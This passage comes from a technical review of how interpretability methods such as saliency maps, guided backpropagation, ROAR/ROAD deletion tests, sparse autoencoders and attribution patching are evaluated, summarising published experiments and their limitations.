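where $N$ is the number of filters and $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. The active filters all lean towards the patch and scatter evenly in other directions, so their average is a copy of the patch at a different brightness. The class doesn't appear on the right-hand side at all. The plain gradient keeps the filters with negative $v_i$, which cancel the positive ones on average, and only noise remains.

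Patch size also matters, because a few filters can cover the possible directions in a small patch. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than one with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image.

Unlike a network with random filters, a trained network blocks patches that contain no edge or other learned pattern, so guided backpropagation redraws only part of the photograph. The result looks even more like an explanation. Nie and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on the trained classifier VGG-16 by altering a photograph of a panda very slightly until the network labelled it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided map hardly changed. The guided map also stayed nearly the same when they computed it for a different class, or when they randomised the fully connected layers at the top, but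 it became blurred when they randomised the first convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the early layers that detect edges and textures, and very little on the layers that distinguish between classes.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures in randomisation tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too. Similar maps would then not be evidence against the method. They suspect the same problem affects ImageNet, where a single centred object usually determines the label.

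They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from the map of a random network. In one, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into one image and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. The two methods also behaved alike on pictures containing a digit and a geometric shape, where one network had learned to name the digit and another the shape.

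These results rest on example pictures, but they show that guided backpropagation can pass the weight test. They are compatible with the findings of Nie and colleagues, who compared maps for different classes in one network, while Yona and Greenfeld compared maps from different networks. A network that learns to ignore baboons could do so in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation would reflect that but still be unable to tell one class from another. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

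Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomised. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which does badly in such rankings. They ranked the regions of 1,000 ImageNet images by each method's scores, replaced the top 30 regions with blurred copies one after another, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of their order in the weight test.

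Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. The SSIM of two patches $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated patches have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero. A method that printed fresh random noise every time would get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, and the test cannot separate that noise from a real response to the new weights.

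The other part arises because randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for two groups of activations that feed into one neuron through random weights. If the groups are equal in size and every activation in one is at least ten times any in the other, the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger group at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, where skip connections copy the signal past each block of layers, randomising one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed only in part, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent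 it.

Binder and colleagues accept that maps should change when a network's behaviour changes. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether a method's maps change at all, and they stress keeping the signs of the scores. They cite a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the test when the scores keep their signs.

Passing the randomisation tests shows that the scores depend on the model, but not that they predict the effect of any intervention. If a program seeded a random number generator with a network's weights and gave each pixel a random number, its maps would change completely in both tests but would be useless for predicting what happens when someone covers a pixel. The plain gradient also passed, but its ranking did no better than a random one when other researchers deleted the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network.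 A failure can be more informative if the task allows the maps to differ, because a method that doesn't take account of the layers that determine the class cannot explain the classification.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also train a network to rely on a feature they have chosen, then check whether the heatmap highlights it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

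They compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that put all the relevance on the background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. With a more lenient ideal, weighted by each method's own map of the background without the animal, every method scored at least 0.78. Guided backpropagation did about as well as the plain gradient on both measures, even though only the gradient had passed the weight test.

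Mislabelled training images were harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained on it with the right label and the other with the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99, and they conclude that the methods may be ineffective for finding mislabelled images. But nobody knew the correct map for either network. The two networks could have used the same pixels to reach opposite answers, in which case similar maps would be accurate.

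The same paper reports a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw each network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. The network that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 with gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients heatmaps, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the network anyway. They rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong.

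In the background experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't. One of their tasks was to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and they added a hospital tag to every training image in one age group. They counted a network as reliant on the tag only if adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them into that group. For a normal network the figure had to be below 10%. The table gives the SSIM for this task:

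| Method | Reliant network, tagged images: match with the tag | Normal network, tagged images: match with the tag | Untagged images: similarity of the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation found the tag best when the network relied on it, but it also highlighted the tag most when the network did not, as one would expect from a method that redraws conspicuous parts of an image. The other methods also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it, so a bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence that the network uses it.

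The last column represents a user who has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation gave such similar maps for the two networks that this user would notice nothing wrong. The gradient maps differed more, but a user rarely has a sound network for comparison, and the difference would not show that a tag caused it. When the planted signal was a blurred background, every method performed poorly even on images that contained it.

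Adebayo and colleagues warned only some of the 200 participants in a study about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw no explanation. The maps made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. With a warning, the median rating with SmoothGrad was still 3, and it fell to 2 only with a method that tests the network for concepts the user has named in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and is more favourable, concluding that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations.

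### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In 2025, researchers extended the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few active units, called latents, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each latent represents one concept, and they use latents from sparse autoencoders, or from the related transcoders, as the components that receive attribution scores in a circuit. In a common automated quality check, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it, and a model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active. This is close to a plausibility test with a language model in place of the person.

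Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of these models with random weights. On the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but scores fell almost to chance for a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random representation. On the smallest model, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one.

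The latents themselves were different. In the random models they tended to fire on one or a few words, while in the trained model they became less tied to particular words in the later layers. A latent that fires only on one word is easy to describe and may earn a high score, but it reflects the text more than anything the model computed. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture learned computation in trained models, but that the average description score does not show it.

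Other measures separate trained from random models better. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders on a trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model scored clearly higher than those on a random version on most measures that use labelled concepts, but only slightly higher on automated descriptions. They scored lower on one measure, which disturbs selected latents and checks the effect on classifiers for particular concepts. *SAEBench* also warns that these comparisons can mislead, because such classifiers start from a lower accuracy on a random model.

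In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. Each latent has a direction, the pattern it adds to the activations. Their mildest restriction kept every direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, these autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for unrestricted ones.

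They also matched the unrestricted ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.72, on a test that intervenes on the model. Researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The procedure learns which of the 73,728 latents to replace, so it may find a combination that works even if the individual latents mean little. An intervention can succeed without confirming the researchers' interpretation of the parts they changed, so intervention tests need random controls as well.

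The near-tie is less damaging than it seems, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. Korznikov and colleagues did not run these checks on transcoders and do not claim that the same gaps would appear there.

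## Deleting the important inputs, with and without retraining

Unlike randomisation tests, deletion tests change the image instead of the network. Researchers cover the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the network's output falls. Such tests are older than the 2018 criticism of saliency maps. Bach and colleagues ran one in 2015, in the paper that introduced LRP, by flipping the pixels of binary images one at a time in order of relevance.

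### Covering pixels in order of importance

Later that year, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into blocks of 9×9 pixels and replaced the blocks with random noise one at a time, starting with the block that the heatmap ranked highest. They scored each method by the average fall in the class score $f$ over the whole sequence, which they call the area over the perturbation curve:

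$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. If two replacements take the class score from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the falls from the original score are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.3. Replacing the same two blocks in the opposite order might take the score from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.3, an average fall of 0.23.

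Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and replaced 100 blocks in each image, about 16% of its area. LRP did best on all three datasets. Deconvolution, an older method that also discards negative signals on the way back through the network, came second, and the gradient came last. The gradient's order was worse than a random one on scenes from SUN397, but clearly better than random for the early replacements on scenes from MIT Places. The same classifier handled both datasets but had trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients explain little about images unlike the training data.

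All five authors had helped to develop LRP, though they point out that the test doesn't use LRP's conservation rule. The result also doesn't show that the gradient is wrong about the effect of tiny changes. The test destroys whole blocks, and an exactly correct gradient can still rank them poorly.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues turned the procedure into a pair of scores that researchers still use widely. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, trace this history and analyse the scores mathematically. For the deletion score, one replaces the pixels with a reference value, such as black, until none of the original image remains, and averages the class probability along the way:

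$$\mathrm{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(I^{(k)}\big)$$

where $I^{(k)}$ is the image after the top $k$ of its $N$ pixels have gone. A good ranking gives a low score. The insertion score starts from the reference image and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a high score. For one photograph of an albatross, integrated gradients got a deletion score of 0.27. A network that stayed certain of the albatross until 27% of the pixels had gone, and then lost it completely, would get the same score.

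Deletion and insertion tests can favour different rankings of the same features. Suppose a network's score for "albatross" is 5 when the whole bird is visible. Either eye adds 3, the second adds nothing more, and the beak adds 2. Inserting an eye first gives scores of 3, 5 and 5, while inserting the beak first gives 2, 5 and 5, so the insertion test favours an eye. Deleting the beak first leaves 3, 3 and 0, while deleting an eye first leaves at best 5, 2 and 0 because the other eye still adds 3, so the deletion test favours the beak.

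SHAP's theoretical scores for this network are 2 for the beak and 1.5 for each eye. Sorting the features by these scores gives the best order for deletion but not for insertion. Hama and colleagues show more generally that sorting by SHAP scores does not always give the best result. It does when the output is a sum of the features' separate effects, or an increasing function of such a sum.

Both tests also depend only on how the attribution scores rank the inputs. Multiplying the top score by ten changes neither result. Interventional faithfulness requires the scores to predict the size of effects, and a good result on these tests can't show that they do.

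The reference value affects the result too. Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the photograph because the network might mistake an oval patch of real pixels on plain grey for a balloon. For deletion, however, blurring may remove too little information if the network can recognise blurred objects. Hama and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the reference image differs from the photograph in only a few pixels, chosen so that the network gives it another label. A deletion test with this reference would suggest that the classification depends on very few pixels, while an insertion test that starts from a blurred image might suggest that it depends on many. Both results would be correct, because the tests measure the effects of different replacements.

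### Images unlike any in training

A deletion test gives the network images with black or noisy holes. The output may fall because these images are unlike those it was trained on, and this problem motivates Madsen and colleagues' validity condition.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) compared the effect of deleting pixels with and without retraining. A ResNet-50 classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it.

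Deletion tests therefore need a random ranking for comparison, but this solves only part of the problem. Two rankings may remove the same number of pixels, one as scattered specks and the other as a single patch, and one of the resulting images may be much less like the network's training data than the other.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. Accuracy stayed level until all 12 were removed if they retrained the model. They conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong result.

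The formula for their data allows another interpretation, because all 16 features share a strong source of noise and a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel it. In a simpler case, one feature might be signal plus noise and another the noise alone, so that a model recovers the signal by subtracting the second from the first. The second feature carries no information about the label by itself, but this model depends on it, and its output gets worse without it. In the 16-feature dataset, a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. On this interpretation, the two tests disagreed because the test without retraining measured which features the original model depended on, while the test with retraining measured whether a new model could do without them.

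### Removing and retraining

In their remove and retrain (ROAR) procedure, Hooker and colleagues train a network, compute a heatmap for every training and test image, and replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train another network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

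They applied this to 18 estimators on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes), removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. The two tests produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all.

Two of the estimators are variants of SmoothGrad, here with 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each copy's map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the maps. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, when only a tenth of each image remains:

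| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4 | 53.4 |

When Hooker and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels ranked most important and retrained the network, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, and no better than an edge filter, which does not use the network. This held on all three datasets and at every level of removal, except that guided backpropagation slightly beat random choice when only 10% of pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad often did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than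 everything else. Without retraining, the three basic methods had all seemed to work.

The right-hand column complicates the "worse than random" result. For the gradient, the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels supports an accuracy of 67.6%, and the lowest-scoring tenth supports 66.8%. Both are more useful than a random tenth.

The sign of the scores explains at least some of this. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive gradient to the most negative, which put pixels with large negative gradients at the bottom even though they also strongly affect the class score. When they squared the scores, so that only size counted, all three methods did slightly better than random pixels. Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 saliency map also shows only the size of the derivative, so the signed gradient that did worse than random in ROAR is not the one shown in the original heatmaps.

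VarGrad shows the opposite pattern. Models reach 53.4% accuracy with the tenth of the pixels it ranks highest and only 10.4% with the tenth it ranks lowest, so its ranking does separate the parts of an image that identify the object from the parts that don't. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image, but they left the reason to future work.

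### Two different claims

A deletion test measures what one network does when its input changes, while ROAR measures how much information about the label is left for a new network to learn from. The same heatmap can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a network recognises polar bears by the snow around them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, and it does well in a deletion test because covering the snow makes the network fail. In ROAR, a new network trains on pictures without the snow and learns to recognise the bears themselves. It may be just as accurate as the original, in which case the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

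Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmap. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. They test several levels of removal because they expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information is gone.

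That defence works better for their 16 features than for photographs. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that deleting them removes little information until whole regions are gone. And the snow example requires only a second way to do the task, not redundant pixels within the snow. ROAR therefore suits questions about a dataset, such as which parts of a retinal scan contain signs of disease, but it is an indirect way to find out what an existing network relies on.

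### When the holes give away the answer

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes left by the deleted pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

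To test how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but showed it only which pixels an attribution method had selected, without their colours. When integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad selected the pixels, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

They separate the information in the holes from the information in the remaining pixels with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ measures how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$, and a bar means "given":

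$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if a network can tell exactly which pixels were replaced. This is easy when the fill is a solid colour. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot the replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes.

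The leak may also have contributed to the poor results of gradients and integrated gradients in ROAR. Any method that responds to the object produces masks that contain some information about the class, and comparing it with random masks, which contain none, penalises the method for this.

Rong and colleagues' Remove and Debias (ROAD) method makes removed pixels harder for a network to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each pixel directly beside, above or below it and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that the network can't detect the averaging.

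A sensible benchmark should rank attribution methods in broadly the same order whether one removes the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. With a solid fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orderings of eight methods was −0.01. With ROAD's fill it was 0.61. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the version of integrated gradients with ordinary SmoothGrad ranked last of four under the solid fill and first under ROAD's fill. The version with VarGrad dropped from second to fourth, and the one with SmoothGrad-Squared was third both times. The order of these methods therefore depends partly on the fill, at least for small images.

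With the new fill, retraining made little difference to the ranking of methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the computing time to about 1% of ROAR's. Without retraining, ROAD tests the original network again, so in its usual form it is a deletion test with a subtler way of replacing pixels.

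*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), a later attempt at a better benchmark, starts from the same diagnosis. It describes the leak as a spurious correlation between mask and label that the retrained model exploits.

### Blurring a map improves its score

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) reports a different weakness, which also affects ROAD. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, a heatmap edited without looking at the image, the label or the network cannot contain more information about the network than the original did. If such an edit improves the ROAR score, the improvement is not evidence of a better explanation.

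They prove that this can happen with a two-bit example. The input is two coin flips, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the label is $X_1$. A heatmap gives the bit it marks as important a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. Which bit it marks depends on the network and the attribution method, and each bit is equally likely to be marked.

ROAR removes the higher-scoring bit. If that is $X_1$, a retrained network has 50% accuracy, which is chance. If it is $X_2$, the label can still be read from $X_1$ and accuracy is 100%. The average accuracy is 75%.

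Suppose we replace both scores with their sum, then subtract a tiny amount from the second. The sum is 3 in either case, so every heatmap becomes the same, with $X_1$ scored slightly higher. ROAR then always removes $X_1$, and accuracy is always 50%. The edited heatmap does better on ROAR, but it no longer depends on the network.

The edit in this example happens to favour the bit that determines the label, so the proof shows only that such a failure is possible. To test whether it happens with real heatmaps, Song and colleagues blurred them slightly. They made 81 comparisons, covering three image datasets, nine kinds of map (including random pixels and an edge filter) and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them and the average ROAD score in 78, though some of the differences were small. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

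They had tried blurring because of a comparison between two random rankings on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. One removes random pixels and the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in percent:

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

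Neither ranking uses any information from a network, yet the rectangle counts as an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard. Deleting it removes all the pixels in an area together, so a retrained network can't fill in the gaps from their neighbours.

The smoothness of unedited maps also correlated with their scores. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. Across methods, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the amount removed. The smooth maps could still be right, because a map that correctly picks out a whole object is also smooth.

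It does reopen the question of why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared performed best. Hooker and colleagues compared them with random pixels and an edge filter, both of which scatter the holes, but not with a random rectangle. Their best estimator reduced accuracy on Birdsnap to 5.2% at 90% removal, and Song and colleagues' rectangle reduced accuracy to 5.3% on their own set of birds. The datasets and training differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the published comparison cannot rule out that compact holes caused much of the drop. VarGrad's large gap between its top and bottom tenths suggests that it also locates the object, though a blob in the middle of each photograph might produce such a gap too, since photographers tend to centre their subjects.

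Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD, but they advise against ranking methods by these scores alone and recommend reporting each map's total variation next to its score.

### How researchers use these tests now

Researchers now often combine several of these tests. In an early example, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues compared methods using weight randomisation, deletion and insertion, and ROAR. They remark that integrated gradients and other methods with strong theoretical backing score relatively low on feature-removal tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD as well as ordinary deletion and insertion scores, because the shape of the removed regions can leak information. It adds three measures of how well the maps locate the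 object and treats the agreement as further support, although locating the object is different from explaining the network.

Applied work also uses these tests. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, tested whether their network, which is small enough to run on a phone, relies on the signer's hand or on the classroom behind it. On 200 images, Grad-CAM did better than random pixels on both deletion (0.081 against 0.211, lower is better) and insertion (0.888 against 0.605, higher is better). The maps also lost their focus on the hand after the researchers randomised the network's last layers. A newer variant, Grad-CAM++, drew tighter maps around the fingers but was less faithful on both scores.

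This is much better evidence than a gallery of heatmaps, but random pixels are a weak baseline for maps as smooth as Grad-CAM's. A blob in the centre of the image would have been a stronger one, especially if signers hold their hands near the middle.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, accept a heatmap only if it beats such controls. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, so the researchers built a detector for AI-generated ones and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for its verdict. Their controls are random noise, a blob in the centre and the image's edges, none of which use the detector. A map must beat the best of these by a margin whose 95% interval lies above zero. For the deletion test, the best control was random noise.

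No attribution method beat random noise on an early version of the detector. That detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and its output hardly varied, so there was little for a heatmap to explain. The result is therefore weak evidence that attribution fails in general.

Kuturin and colleagues tested whether seventeen maps beat random noise on an improved detector. Twelve did on 200 photographs with local AI edits, and eight did on 60 fully generated images. The five that failed on the edited photographs were the centre blob, the edge map and three variants of Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad beat noise on both sets.

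The centre blob uses no information about the detector, yet it overlapped with the edited area almost as well as the best method did, with a precision score of 0.462 against 0.466. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the effect, was among the best methods in the deletion test but scored only 0.256 for overlap. A researcher who judged the maps by location would therefore have ranked the blob above occlusion.

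Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge limits to even the improved result. For that result, they deleted regions only by blurring them. Their version of occlusion also uses blurring, so the test may overstate how well occlusion performs. On the early detector, filling the regions with the average colour reversed the sign of the results for one family of methods. They regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

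### Methods that train on the test

Choosing between methods by their deletion scores gives researchers a reason to optimise the score directly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a second network to draw heatmaps for a fixed classifier, with an objective that combines the deletion and insertion scores. Gradients cannot pass through the step that sorts pixels, so the paper replaces it with a smooth approximation in which each region is partly in the top $k$. The second network can then learn from how the classifier responds to the altered images.

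On ImageNet, with a vision transformer classifier, the method got a deletion score of 0.138, compared with 0.186 for integrated gradients and 0.142 for the best competing method. It could also be trained on each test image before producing the final map. Three steps of this training improved the deletion score to 0.122 and raised the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649, the highest in the comparison.

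This is fine for a narrow claim. Someone who wants to know which regions to cover to lower this classifier's output fastest should search for them, and the score measures how well the search went. The same score is less reliable as evidence that the map shows how the classifier normally recognises a goldfish, because an optimiser can find patterns of holes that exploit a weakness of the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues recognise this risk for single pixels, so they rank whole regions during training, vary the size and position of the regions at random, and penalise isolated bright spots.

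Those precautions also favour smooth maps, which score better under ROAR and ROAD even if the smoothing adds no information. Schinagl and colleagues report gains on ROAD as a check that their results are not artefacts of the training objective, but Song and colleagues' findings make that check less independent than it seems. A better check measures something the training did not target. When Schinagl and colleagues dimmed each image according to its heatmap and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, the rival method that had scored slightly worse on deletion did best, with an average drop of 11.2%, against 12.5% for their own method with training and 15.9% without it. They acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

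### The gradient under three kinds of test

The plain gradient's results under randomisation, deletion and ROAR are compatible, though they look contradictory, because each test bears on a different claim. A score can depend on the trained weights and still poorly predict the effect of destroying a whole block, and neither fact settles what a new network could learn from the pixels that remain. None of these tests checks whether the gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, which is true by definition.

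| Test | What it measures | Result for the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation (Adebayo and colleagues) | Whether the map changes when the network loses its training | Passes |
| Deletion (Samek and colleagues) | How fast this network's score falls as noise replaces the top-ranked blocks | Worse than random on SUN397, better at first on MIT Places |
| ROAR, signed scores (Hooker and colleagues) | How much a new network can learn without the top-ranked pixels | Worse than random |
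| ROAR, size of scores only (Hooker and colleagues) | The same | Slightly better than random |

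## Checking gradient scores against activation patching

Researchers can test whether gradient scores inside a language model predict the size of an effect, which deletion tests do not check. They pick a component and a replacement value, then use the gradient to predict how the output will change, a method called attribution patching. They then run the model with the replacement and compare the actual change with the prediction.

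### A straight-line estimate of a patch

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the second prompt. Let $M$ be the output measure, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", as a function of that one activation. Activation patching measures $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $M$ with a straight line that has the right height and slope at $a$:

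$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot \nabla M(a)$$

Subtracting $M(a)$ leaves the attribution patching estimate, the activation difference times the gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla M(a)$$

If a head's output changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, the estimate is $-2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-1) = -2$. When the replacement activation $a'$ is zero, the formula is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

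Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, to get $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass to get every gradient. Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each component. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares the two methods for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching needs roughly 30,000 times less compute. Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones. Patching single neurons would take far more forward passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion pairs of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

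The gradient estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs from the slope further along. Sundararajan and colleagues criticized the plain gradient using the toy network $f(a) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$, whose variable $a$ is treated here as an internal activation. Patching $a$ from 2 to 0 has a true effect of −1, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient estimate is $(0 - 2) \times 0 = 0$. Integrated gradients correctly gives −1.

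If we patch in the other direction, from 0 to 2, the slope at the start is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the true effect of 1. This overestimate does less harm than a score of zero, because a component with an exaggerated score gets tested with activation patching, which corrects the score, while a component with a score of zero may never be tested. Nanda therefore presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and cares more about false negatives than false positives.

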